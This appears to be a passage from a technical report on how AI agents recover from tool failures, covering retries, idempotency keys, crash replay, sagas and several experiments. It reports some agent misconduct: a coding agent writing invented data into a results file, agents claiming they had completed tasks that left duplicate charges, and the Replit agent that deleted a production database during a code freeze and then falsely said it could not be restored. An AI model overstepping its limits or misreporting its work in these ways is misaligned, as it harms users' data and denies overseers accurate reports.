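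The agents that Iannillo and colleagues tested switched tools more often than they retried, so the conclusion that agents treat every failure as transient goes too far. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) even found models retrying too little. After a temporary error, when the same call would have worked, five of the six models in their first test repeated it in at most 37% of cases. Together, the two studies suggest that the kind of error has little influence on what models do next.

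The MCP-Injector results come from only two models from the same family, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent, so the experiment shows almost nothing about how agents handle those. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, but the margin of error is wide. Zhu and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence that size alone won't solve the problem. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on ordinary tasks but only 5 points in recovery.

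### Retrying a tool and resampling a model

In an agent pipeline, "retry" can mean retrying a tool or resampling a model. Retrying a tool means sending the same request again in case conditions have changed, perhaps because the server has restarted, so waiting often helps. Resampling a model means sending the same prompt again in case the random draw differs, and waiting does nothing for a model that misread an invoice. If the software always picks the model's most likely next piece of text and runs deterministically, as in the experiments by Woo and colleagues, resampling returns exactly the same output.

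It is tempting to calculate the benefit of resampling from the average success rate. Suppose that a model succeeds with probability 0.95 on 80% of tasks and with probability 0.05 on the other 20%. Its average success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. Suppose also that a perfect checker catches every wrong answer, so the harness can keep trying until one is right. If every attempt had an independent 77% chance, four attempts would succeed with probability

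1 − 0.23⁴ = 99.7%.

But all four attempts are at the same task, which is either easy or hard for this model. The correct calculation treats the two groups separately:

0.8 × (1 − 0.05⁴) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.95⁴) = 83.7%.

Four attempts solve nearly all the easy tasks but fewer than one in five of the hard ones. Reaching a 99.7% success rate would take more than 80 attempts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) describes samples on one question as sharing a success probability and being independent only once that probability is fixed.

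A failure therefore makes it more likely that the task is hard. The chance that the task is hard is 20% before the first attempt, and it rises to 0.19 / 0.23, or 83%, after one failure and to 99% after two. The chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 77% to 21% and then to 6%.

Real tasks show a similar spread. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks, one of Anthropic's Opus models tried each task eight times. It passed 6 tasks on every attempt and failed 8 on every attempt, so even a perfect checker choosing among the attempts could have completed only 17 of the 25 tasks, or 68%. The model's average pass rate was at least 32.7%. If every attempt had independently succeeded at that rate, the model would be expected to pass more than 95% of the tasks at least once.

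*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) considers success rates that follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) instead of two groups. The share of tasks still unsolved after *n* attempts then shrinks roughly as *n*^(−α), where a small α means that many tasks are almost impossible for the model. With α = 0.5, four times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that results from eight attempts per task can't determine what eighty would achieve without further assumptions about the tasks.

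These figures are also optimistic because they assume a perfect checker. A real checker sometimes accepts a wrong answer, and the harness then stops trying.

### When to retry, change the request, escalate or stop

Let *q* be the chance that another identical attempt succeeds, given the failures so far. Let *V* be the value of success and *c* the downside of the attempt, including delay, extra load and the risk of repeating a side effect. The attempt is worth making only if *q* × *V* exceeds *c*. If *V* is ten times *c*, *q* has to exceed 10%. In the example above, that justifies a resample after the first failure, when *q* is 21%, but not after the second, when it is 6%.

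For tools, *q* depends mainly on the kind of error. It is close to zero for a permanent fault and may be high for a temporary one after a suitable wait. Woo and colleagues sort errors into temporary, fixable, unrecoverable and ambiguous ones. Combined with the calculation above, this gives the following rule:

| What the harness knows | Next step |
|---|---|
| The error is temporary and repeating is safe | Send the same request after backoff with jitter, within the deadline and the retry budget |
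| The call timed out and may have had a side effect | Find out whether it took effect before repeating it |
| The error names a mistake in the request | Correct the request and send it once |
| The model's output failed a check | Resample once, then change the prompt, the evidence or the model |
| The fault persists | Use another tool if one exists, otherwise escalate to a person |
| The agent lacks permission | Stop and tell the user |
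| The kind of error is unclear | Retry once if that is safe, then treat the fault as permanent |

Changing the request helps most when the input caused the error. If a misleading ticket led to the mistaken $300 charge, correcting the ticket will help more than resampling.

The rule depends on classifying errors correctly, and error codes do not always provide enough information to do so. Anthropic's API returns code 429 when a customer sends requests too quickly, which is a temporary problem, but also when the customer has reached a monthly spending cap, in which case retries keep failing until access resumes. Woo and colleagues wrote rules for guessing the kind of error from the wording of its message. On the visible errors in Zhu's benchmark, the rules led to the right guidance for 29.8%, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. Even so, the guidance raised success on these errors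 by 14 percentage points for small models and 10 for larger ones. Success was a further 17 to 19 points higher in a separate setup where the harness had access to the exact kind of every fault and supplied the guidance itself. This is a good reason for tools to include in their error messages whether a retry can help.

Woo and colleagues also tested the guidance on a coding agent whose data service refused access. Without the guidance, the agent kept sending requests, and in 5 of 12 runs it wrote a results file with invented data. In another 12 runs, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) added a note that retrying could not fix the error and that the agent should tell the user. In all of these runs, the agent made one request and reported the problem.

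## Idempotent actions and the problem of the lost reply

When the billing agent's $30 charge times out, the agent doesn't know whether the customer has paid, and a retry might charge the card twice. Some failures are less ambiguous. Leach points out in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a post from the payment company Stripe, that a client that couldn't connect to the server can be fairly sure nothing happened and can try again.

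### At most once, at least once, exactly once

A caller that sends the charge once and never repeats it guarantees that the customer pays at most once, but occasionally the customer doesn't pay at all. Repeating the charge until a reply confirms success guarantees at least one payment, with an occasional double charge. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes both of these weaker guarantees as relatively simple to achieve. An exactly-once effect is harder because the service must charge the customer once, however many copies of the request the network delivers.

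The action determines which of the weaker guarantees is better. Sample code from AWS runs a card charge at most once, with retries switched off. It runs an update to a user's record, which is harmless to repeat, at least once.

A queue that hands each task to a worker exactly once does not remove the problem, because the worker can still crash after it charges the card and before it records the charge. A second program that tracked the worker would have the same gap between acting and recording. Brooker (2014), discussing such queues, knows of no good solution for all side effects and suspects that none exists. According to Brooker, designing tasks to have the same effect no matter how often they run works well in practice.

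### Actions that are safe to repeat

An action *f* is idempotent if doing it twice leaves things in the same state as doing it once, that is, if *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). Setting a customer's balance to $0 is idempotent, but subtracting $30 from it is not.

Some actions are idempotent without any extra work. Leach's examples are the web's PUT and DELETE requests, which replace or remove a whole record. Many services offer both these and actions that need extra work. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* lists actions that are idempotent by default, such as permanently shutting down a rented virtual machine, and others that are idempotent only if the caller supplies a token.

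A naturally idempotent action is safe to retry only if nothing else has changed the same data since the first attempt. Suppose the agent marks a ticket as resolved, the reply gets lost, and the customer reopens the ticket. A retry will close it again. The agent can avoid this with a conditional write, which asks the service to mark the ticket as resolved only if its status is still "in progress".

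### Idempotency keys

Two identical requests to charge $30 could be one request sent twice or two separate purchases, and their contents don't show which. To distinguish the two cases, the client generates a unique identifier for each charge, called an idempotency key, and sends it with the original request and every retry. If the key is new, the service executes the charge and saves the result. If the service has already completed a charge under that key, it returns the saved result without charging the card again. The service must check and claim the key in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of a request arrive together, it could find the key unused both times and charge the card twice.

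Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes such a promise in detail. Under version 1 of Stripe's API, the service saves the first result once execution has begun and returns it for every repeated request with the same key, even if that result was an error. It saves nothing if it rejects the request before execution, for example because a parameter is invalid. If the same key arrives with different parameters, the service returns an error, so a client can't accidentally use one key for two different charges.

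According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, code 409 can mean that a request with the same key is still running. The client should then wait and retry with that key, because a new one could start a second charge. Code 500, a server error, leaves the outcome unknown, so the client must check what happened before using a new key. Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours, and retrying with a deleted key can also start a second charge, so a client that still has no answer by then should stop retrying and investigate. Version 2 of the API, described in Stripe's *API v2 overview*, recognises keys for 30 days and runs a failed request again when the client retries it with the same key.

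An idempotency key only prevents duplicates. If the model writes $300 instead of $30, the customer still pays $300, though only once. Stripe rejects a corrected amount sent under the same key, so the agent has to find out what happened to the original charge before it can fix the mistake.

### Why checking first is not enough

Without a key, an agent can check the customer's charges after a timeout and resend the charge only if it is missing. Li proves that this method cannot always work.

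The proof compares two situations. In the first, the request is lost and the service will never execute it. In the second, the request is delayed and the service will execute it δ seconds after the timeout. The agent gets the same timeout in both, and every lookup gives the same answer until the delayed charge appears in the list.

Suppose the agent's policy always completes the task in the first situation within *T* seconds. To do that, it must send the charge again within those *T* seconds. Now let δ be longer than *T* + λ, where λ is the time a new charge takes to appear in the list. In the second situation, the agent has seen the same evidence up to the moment of resending, so it resends the charge there too. The delayed request then goes through, and the customer pays twice. For example, if the agent always settles such cases within ten minutes and the list is always current, any request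 that lands after eleven minutes produces a duplicate.

A more intelligent agent can't reason its way around this, because it has no information that distinguishes the two situations. It can decline to resend the charge and leave the task unfinished, or ask someone who can see the service's pending requests. If the service guarantees that no request stays in flight for longer than Δ seconds, the agent can also wait Δ + λ seconds after the timeout and then check the list, knowing that the answer is final. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

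Li's second proposition is that reusing one key is enough to make a request take effect exactly once, provided that the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome to repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The client keeps sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, so at least one copy takes effect. No more than one does, because all copies carry that key, including the delayed original and any duplicates the network makes.

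Real services may not meet all of these conditions. Stripe's version 1 returns a saved error on every retry, so a client that retries until it succeeds could continue past the 24-hour limit and start a second charge. Version 2 comes closer to the proposition because it executes failed requests again, but its keys also expire. In practice the policy needs a stopping time, after which someone has to investigate.

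### The LIMBO experiment

Li measured how agents cope with such failures in LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents carried out 12 kinds of task, such as billing several customers and notifying the finance team. Each task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once.

LIMBO has 12 fault modes, which it attaches to a chosen call. Some are explicit, such as a rate limit. Others hide the outcome of the request, so the agent receives the same timeout message whether or not the service executed it. A ledger records every effect that actually occurs, and ordinary code, rather than a language model, grades the run against it. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

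The study covered nine models from five companies. Most runs used a minimal harness, and some used one of three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. There were 25,930 graded runs in all. At first, only the billing service and one of the four social media platforms accepted idempotency keys. Li then gave four of the models a second version of the tools in which every write that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key. These are the shares of runs with a duplicate:

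| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Six frontier models, original tools | Four models, original tools | Four models, keys on every write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
| Executed, but the server reported an error | Code 500 | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| Executed after the timeout | Timeout | 56% | 61% | 9% |
| Delivered and executed twice | Success | 74% | 74% | 7% |

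The group of four has higher figures for the first two faults than the frontier models do because it includes a weaker model.

Frontier models rarely repeated a write after a lost reply because they first checked whether it had gone through. Checking failed when the original request took effect late, because the agent found nothing and resent the request while the first was still on its way. Some agents waited before checking, but they allowed for the delay in displaying a write and not for any delay in carrying it out. LIMBO's Sent folder, for instance, can take two minutes to show a new email. If the email leaves 90 seconds after the request, it may not appear until 210 seconds have passed, so an agent that looks two minutes after the timeout is too early. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate.

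Giving agents a way to check whether a write had succeeded sometimes led to more duplicates. On writes with no lookup, duplicates occurred in 13% of runs with hidden faults, compared with 28% where the lookup was always current and 31% where it lagged. When agents could not check, they usually asked the simulated human operator, who knew what had happened, but when they had a lookup, they trusted its result.

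Double delivery gives the agent no warning, so only a key sent with the first request can prevent the duplicate. Eight of the nine models had a duplicate rate of 74% or 75% here, which suggests that the rate mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes were unprotected. All these percentages come from runs in which Li caused the fault, so they don't measure how often a deployed agent charges someone twice.

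The agents' final reports were little help in finding the duplicates, and a customer's bank statement would be a better source. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

When Li removed the instruction to act exactly once, the duplicate rate on faults that a lookup could resolve rose from 12% to 22% across six models, with most of the increase in the weaker ones. On late requests, it rose from 58% to 71%. Ordinary users seldom add such an instruction, so the results in the table may be somewhat better than they would get.

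### Waiting compared with keys

If requests never stay in flight for long, waiting is a perfectly good alternative to a key. Li tested a harness that held back each repeated write, waited for a set time after the original request plus the known lag of the lookup, and then checked. The delayed requests landed either after exactly 90 seconds or after a time that varied from 40 seconds to 2 hours. Exactly-once success means that the agent finished the task and produced no duplicates:

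| Policy | Success, 90-second delay | Minutes per run | Success, variable delay | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides, original tools | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write, agent decides | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |
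| Keys on every write, harness adds missing ones | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

When the delay was fixed, waiting two minutes worked better than using keys, because agents didn't always use the keys correctly. When the delay varied, waiting an hour still did worse than using keys, which took about a minute. Li also calculated the best possible result for any waiting policy by giving the harness the exact time each request would land. This policy reached 99% but took 19.5 minutes per run.

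The delays chosen for the test affect this comparison. No request took more than two hours, so a two-hour wait would have covered them all. An engineer who connects an agent to a real service usually can't rely on such a maximum. When a service documents a short maximum delay, waiting takes little time and needs no change to the service.

### Wrappers that check before retrying

A verify-before-retry wrapper is harness code that does the checking on the model's behalf. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe one that works as follows:

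1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or failure, the wrapper passes it on.
3. If the outcome is unclear, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a check written for that particular task, such as whether the customer's account is active and has an activation date.
4. If the check shows that the action took effect, the wrapper reports success. If it shows that the action did not, the wrapper retries with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again until it reaches its limit.

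In tests with one of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite models on two simulated office tasks, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates at the highest fault level from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The comparison favors the wrapper, though, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Each setting also had only 25 runs. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried had fewer duplicates than the full wrapper, about 20% compared with 28%, and completed slightly more tasks.

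Li tried a similar wrapper on stronger models, and it made almost no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved exactly-once success in 77% of runs with or without the wrapper, because the model already checked before retrying. A more elaborate version also added keys where the tools accepted them and blocked repeats it could not verify. With this version, the weakest of the four models improved from 59% to 76%.

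The elaborate version raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate on late requests from 50% to 71%. It told the model that it would check before allowing any identical retry. The model then relied on this check, which could not detect requests still in flight, and asked the human operator for help in 3% of late-request runs instead of 12%. Li suggests that a harness should either add keys silently or say that the outcome is unknown without promising to find out.

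Automatic retries of timeouts and server errors were the most harmful harness feature in the study, and they are also among the most common, with many client libraries including them. They reduced exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. The harness repeated the request before the model knew anything had gone wrong, so the model had no chance to check first, as it usually did.

### When the client rewords its request

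Unlike a conventional program, a model writes its request from scratch on each retry. Its first receipt email might begin "Thank you for your payment of $30" and its second "We have received your $30 payment". A program that compares text would treat these as two different emails.

This undermines a common way of making keys. The wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues built calculates the key from the agent's identity, the action type, the request's contents and the time period. When the wrapper itself resends a stored request, it uses the same key. But if the model rewords the email and calls the tool again, the contents change and so does the key. The key also changes if a new call falls into the next time period.

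The model may also choose a bad key. In LIMBO, once every write accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs with faults. In 432 cases, an agent resent a late request under its original key, and none of these led to a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. The service treats a request with a new key as a different request, so the action happened twice in both cases.

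Li therefore proposes that the harness fix one key for each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies on a retry. Stripe similarly recommends that ordinary software derive a key from an object such as a shopping cart, save the key, and use it for every attempt. The billing agent's harness could use the invoice number plus "charge" for the payment, and the invoice number plus "receipt" for the email. The model can then reword the email on a retry without sending it twice. The harness has to save the key before the first attempt so that the key survives a crash.

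The difficult part is deciding which calls belong to the same intended action. If the key contains too much detail, a reworded retry counts as a new action. A key with too little detail blocks legitimate work. For example, a key made from the customer's name and the amount would suppress the second of two genuine $30 invoices to the same customer. Invoices have numbers, but many agent tasks have no natural identifier, so the harness has to assign one when the task or step begins and track which later calls belong to it.

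RetryBench provides more evidence that the model should not be in charge of the key. Liu and colleagues gave models a single decision: a call had timed out, a lookup showed no effect, and the prompt supplied the original key and explained that reusing it was safe. The tasks involved software development, such as creating a release. In some versions, the prompt also displayed a second key, which would not prevent a duplicate. Only the description of this spare key changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with each description:

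| Description of the spare key | Reused the original key | Used the spare key | Left the task unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spare key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The model may have taken the word "recovery" to mean that the spare key was intended for this situation. Three further phrasings of each kind gave a similar pattern, with 113 correct decisions out of 120 for neutral descriptions and 27 out of 120 for those containing "recovery key". The explicit warning that the spare key was unrelated also did harm by making the model more likely to give up on a task it could have finished safely. Counting duplicates would not have revealed this, because neither the "alternative" nor the "unrelated" description caused any.

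Two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, reused the original key in all 40 decisions under every description. Liu and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning switched off, on only four tasks, and chose the phrases themselves, so the experiment can't show how often a stray key misleads agents in practice. It does show that a few words of description can change whether a model acts safely, even when its rules stay the same. A harness that fills in the key itself removes this risk with little extra work.

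### Better models or better contracts?

LIMBO offers some evidence that better models will solve the problem. After a lost reply, the two weaker models duplicated the write in 18% of runs, compared with 0.5% for the frontier models. On faults that a lookup can resolve, differences between models account for 53% of the variation that Li's statistical model explains, and differences between tool contracts for 30%. In RetryBench, the spare key misled only Luna.

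For faults that no lookup can resolve, the figures are 8% for the model and 81% for the contract. Li concludes that only the contract can solve these cases. But the 81% somewhat understates how much the model matters, because it combines late requests with double deliveries, where nearly all models scored the same. On late requests alone, GPT-6 Astra produced duplicates in 25% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 72%. In the Astra run that Li describes in detail, the agent found no trace of its LinkedIn post and asked the operator instead of posting again. This is good judgement, and better models may show more of it. But asking works only if the operator can find out the answer, and Li's first proposition rules out any solution that relies on lookups alone.

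GPT-5.6 Sol's performance depended heavily on whether its tools accepted keys. In RetryBench, where the tool accepted a key, it made every decision correctly. In LIMBO, where most tools did not accept one, it duplicated 65% of late requests. When Li added keys to every write, its overall duplicate rate fell from 35–37% to 0% in all four harnesses, so missing keys were the main problem, at least for this model.

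The argument for contracts assumes that services will offer them, but MCP, the standard way of connecting agents to tools, doesn't yet require them to. A tool server can mark a tool as idempotent, and the default is that it is not, but the mark is only a hint. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the protocol's maintainers, explains that servers can make false claims, so clients should treat hints from servers they don't trust as information, not as a guarantee. It argues that if safety depends on a claim being true, some other part of the system has to enforce it. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) makes the related criticism that the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency, which leaves the responsibility to the client, and developers may overlook it. Li wants the protocol to include a standard argument for idempotency keys, a lookup for every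 write, and published limits on how long requests can stay in flight and how long their effects can take to appear.

Companies that run agents often can't change the services they use. If an email service doesn't support idempotency keys, the company can put its own tool server in front of it and record which emails the server has sent. This handles retries by the model and lost replies between the agent and the tool server. It doesn't help when the email service's reply to the tool server gets lost, because the tool server then can't tell whether the email was sent. The company still has to choose between at-most-once and at-least-once execution for such actions. A duplicate receipt is only a minor annoyance, so the harness can keep trying. With a bank transfer, it should try once and then have a person check the account.

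## Recovering after a crash: logs, replay and compensating actions

An idempotency key prevents a second charge only if the harness still has the key. Suppose the billing agent has charged the customer's card and is about to email the receipt when the machine running its harness loses power. The harness kept the prompt in memory, so everything the agent had learned so far is lost. A new harness that starts the task from the beginning may charge the customer again, unless a record on disk shows how far the first one got.

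### Checkpoints, logs and durable execution

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state from which the program can resume. A program that saves one every ten minutes may have to redo up to ten minutes of work after a crash. Repeating a calculation is harmless, but repeating a credit card charge can bill the customer twice.

A write-ahead log, which databases have long used for crash recovery, reduces uncertainty about which actions finished. The program writes each action to disk before carrying it out and adds a second entry when the action is complete. After a crash, only actions without a second entry need investigation.

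Durable execution applies the same idea to ordinary programs. Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman (2025), in *Durable AI Loops*, describe how it works for agents in Restate, the engine they develop. The engine saves the result of every model call and tool call in a journal. After a crash, the program runs again from the start, but whenever it reaches a step with a saved result, the engine returns that result instead of executing the step. For the billing agent, the journal might contain:

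1. The model's output, a call to charge $30.
2. The payment service's reply that the charge succeeded.
3. The model's output, a call to email the receipt.

The restarted harness reads these three results from the journal within moments and continues with the email. The same mechanism lets a harness shut down while it waits for a person's approval and resume days later.

### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

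Replay works only if the restarted program runs the same steps in the same order. Ordinary code does this if it doesn't use clocks or random numbers. Suppose the journal held only tool results, and the restarted harness called the model again to choose the first step. This time the model might look up the invoice before charging the card. The harness would then return the journal's first result, a successful charge, as the result of the invoice lookup.

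Models vary in this way even when their tools always give the same answers. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), ten runs of the same task with such tools produced between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences of tool calls on average. The study didn't test a temperature of zero, the setting at which the software always takes the highest-scoring next piece of text instead of drawing at random.

Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem either. According to *GYROval* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. Anthropic's documentation also warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs at this setting.

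The cause is rounding combined with varying server load. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that the batch size changes the order in which the server adds numbers. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that nearly all model services are nondeterministic mainly because their batch size varies with load. When two candidate words have almost the same score, a tiny difference can make the server pick a different one, and the rest of the output continues from that word.

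Engineers can fix this with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were identical with such software, but *GYROval* puts the loss of throughput at about a third. It also notes that hosted model services don't currently offer such a guarantee.

Even a deterministic model would not make an agent repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the random numbers does not stop a web page or database row from changing. If either changes, the restarted agent would receive a different prompt and could reasonably choose a different action.

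### Recording every output

The usual remedy is to record the model's outputs along with the tool results, as Restate does and *Tracking State Footprints* recommends. The harness then reuses the recorded outputs during replay instead of calling the model again, so the model doesn't have to give the same answer twice.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each model response under a hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. During replay, the harness recomputes the hash and looks up the response. A strict mode also detects harness code that behaves differently during replay, for example because it reads the clock.

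*Chronicle* (2026) replayed six recorded agent failures 20 times each. Every replay matched the original run, and none called a model. Six cases are few, but a complete recording should produce exactly this result. The harder part is making the recording complete. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists four conditions for a faithful replay:

- The task, code and settings have not changed.
- The code around the model is deterministic when it receives the same inputs.
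- The log contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the program's state.
- The replay checks that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the recorded result.

The first condition fails if a team deploys a new prompt while a task is waiting for approval. The third is easy to overlook when an agent makes several tool calls at once, because the calls may finish in a different order each time. For this reason, Restate requires extra code to support parallel tool calls.

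Even a complete log can leave the outcome of an action unknown. If the harness crashed after it requested the email but before it recorded a reply, the log has an entry for the start of the action but none for its end, and the receipt may or may not have gone out. The harness has to check with the email service, a step called reconciliation.

### Preventing duplicates is not the same as recovering

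Song Xu measured the importance of reconciliation in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. The study used a harness that wrote each action to a ledger before sending it, attached an idempotency key, and checked with the target system after a crash. The target was a small database of alerts, tickets and cases that kept its own independent record of every effect. Xu compared this full design with three simpler ones, and also with versions of the full design that lacked one part. There were 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, with ten kinds of fault. These are the results on each system, where the totals differ because each measure applies to different faults:

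| Design | Effects repeated | Outcome left ambiguous | Effects with no final ledger entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 170 |
| Full design without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full design without the ledger | 0 of 300 | 0 of 100 | 170 of 170 |
| Each simpler design | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Without reconciliation (second row), the harness never duplicated an action, but after every crash that followed an effect, it could not determine whether the effect had occurred. In the billing agent's case, the customer would have paid exactly once, but the task would be unable to continue. The version without the ledger recovered in 200 of 300 trials, while the full design recovered in all 300.

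The result of 0 against 117 is less impressive than it looks, because the simpler designs were bound to do badly without a way to suppress repeated requests or a recovery procedure. In a follow-up test with lost and delayed replies, they repeated every alert and ticket update but no case update, because case updates were conditional writes, which prevent duplicates without the harness.

Xu built both the harness and its target, and replayed 96 saved model responses instead of calling a live model, so the results concern the software around the model. They are good evidence that suppressing duplicates and resolving uncertainty are separate problems, but they can't show how often real agents face either one.

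The full design handled about 42 actions a second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest. On Windows, the median action took about 91 milliseconds longer. This slowdown would hardly matter for an agent that waits several seconds for each model output, but it might for a busy tool server. A more serious drawback is that the full design did not mark an action as finished until it had saved evidence of it. When Xu made these saves fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. A company has to decide in advance whether its agent should stop or carry on when evidence can't be saved.

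### Sagas and compensating actions

Sometimes a task cannot continue. The customer may cancel the order after the charge, or the next service may be permanently down. A database can undo a half-finished transaction by restoring the old values, but no single system can do this across a card processor, an email service and a ticket queue.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called a saga in 1987. A saga divides a long task into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and pairs each step that might need undoing with a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If the task fails after step *j*, the system runs *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁, undoing the latest step first. Other people and programs can see the intermediate states, and a compensating action offsets an effect without erasing it.

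A charge suits this scheme well because a refund offsets it, though the customer will still see both entries on the statement and the company may pay a fee. The refund is also a network request that can time out, so it needs its own idempotency key and log entry. If it fails, the system has to alert someone. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) made 30% of compensating actions fail in one test, and 43 of 600 transactions left an unwanted effect behind. Their system reported all 43. A version without this reporting left unwanted effects in 36 transactions and listed them all as clean.

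Compensating actions do not work for emails, because the customer has already read the first message by the time the agent sends a correction. The only reliable protection is to delay the email until the rest of the task is certain to go ahead, and Atomix is built around this idea.

### How Atomix delays effects

Atomix groups related tool calls into a transaction. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that specifies which data the tool touches and whether its effects are reversible. Reversible actions, such as booking a hotel, run immediately, and the adapter supplies a compensating action, such as cancelling the booking. Atomix queues irreversible actions, such as sending an email, notifies the agent that they are queued, and runs them only when the transaction commits. Before committing, Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same data is pending and checks that the data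 the agent read has not changed. If the transaction fails, Atomix discards the queued actions and runs the compensating actions for those already completed, most recent first.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the email queue with 500 messages that should not have been sent because the surrounding task failed. Sagas sent 400 of them, and checkpoint-and-replay sent 200, since a replayed call sends its email again. Atomix, which holds back effects, sent none. Two older techniques that hold back effects also sent none when the researchers wrote special code for the email tool. Atomix relies on the tool being labelled correctly, and a version that treated email as reversible sent 300 messages.

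Delaying an action works only if no later step needs its result. An agent can delay emailing a receipt because no later step needs the email service's reply, but it can't leave a bank transfer in a queue if it needs the confirmation number to continue. Delay also doesn't fully protect a transaction with two irreversible actions, because the second can fail after the first has gone out.

The researchers then tested recovery on the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. They made tool calls fail at random and counted a task as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or stray effects. The model was GPT-4.1, and each figure comes from 30 tasks:

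| Recovery method | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% |
| Sagas | 37% | 7% |
| No protection | 27% | 0% |

At the higher fault rate, Atomix succeeded on 17 tasks and checkpoint-and-replay on 16. The 95% confidence interval for Atomix's success rate runs from 37% to 75%. A larger comparison of 114 runs gave 67 successes against 61. Chance could easily produce either difference, so transactions had no demonstrable advantage over the simpler method on these tasks. The case for transactions rests mainly on irreversible actions such as sending email.

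Transactions helped most when a tool carried out the action but failed before returning its result. When this was the only kind of fault, at a 10% rate, clean success was 63% for Atomix, 57% for checkpoint-and-replay, 43% for sagas and 30% without protection. When the only fault was duplicate delivery, the unprotected agent did best, at 73% compared with 67% for Atomix. When faults came in bursts of three, Atomix completed 20 of 30 tasks and the unprotected agent completed 18. Outages often come in bursts, so the wide gaps in the table probably overstate the benefit of transactions in practice.

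### The deleted Replit database

A compensating action can restore a deleted database only from a backup, which holds the data as it was at the time of the backup. Later changes can be recovered only if a separate log recorded them.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his production database. Vanlightly, who writes about distributed systems, notes that the agent had instructions not to touch anything because of a code freeze. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds." It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

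The agent's account of the damage was therefore wrong on the most important point. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, and it is unclear from the press reports which is true. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the service had backups and a one-click restore, according to NDTV. He also announced automatic separation of development and production databases.

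If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still restore. Ordinary software can check whether a backup exists, so the harness should get this information from the backup system and show it to the user directly. The backup also has to be stored where the agent doesn't have permission to delete it.

### Handing over a half-finished task

Sometimes replay is impossible, perhaps because the log is incomplete or the code has changed. *Tracking State Footprints* gives the example of a coding agent that crashes after considering several edits but before writing any of them, leaving no record of what it had decided. The paper suggests giving a new agent a record of what its predecessor read and changed, and letting it work out how to continue.

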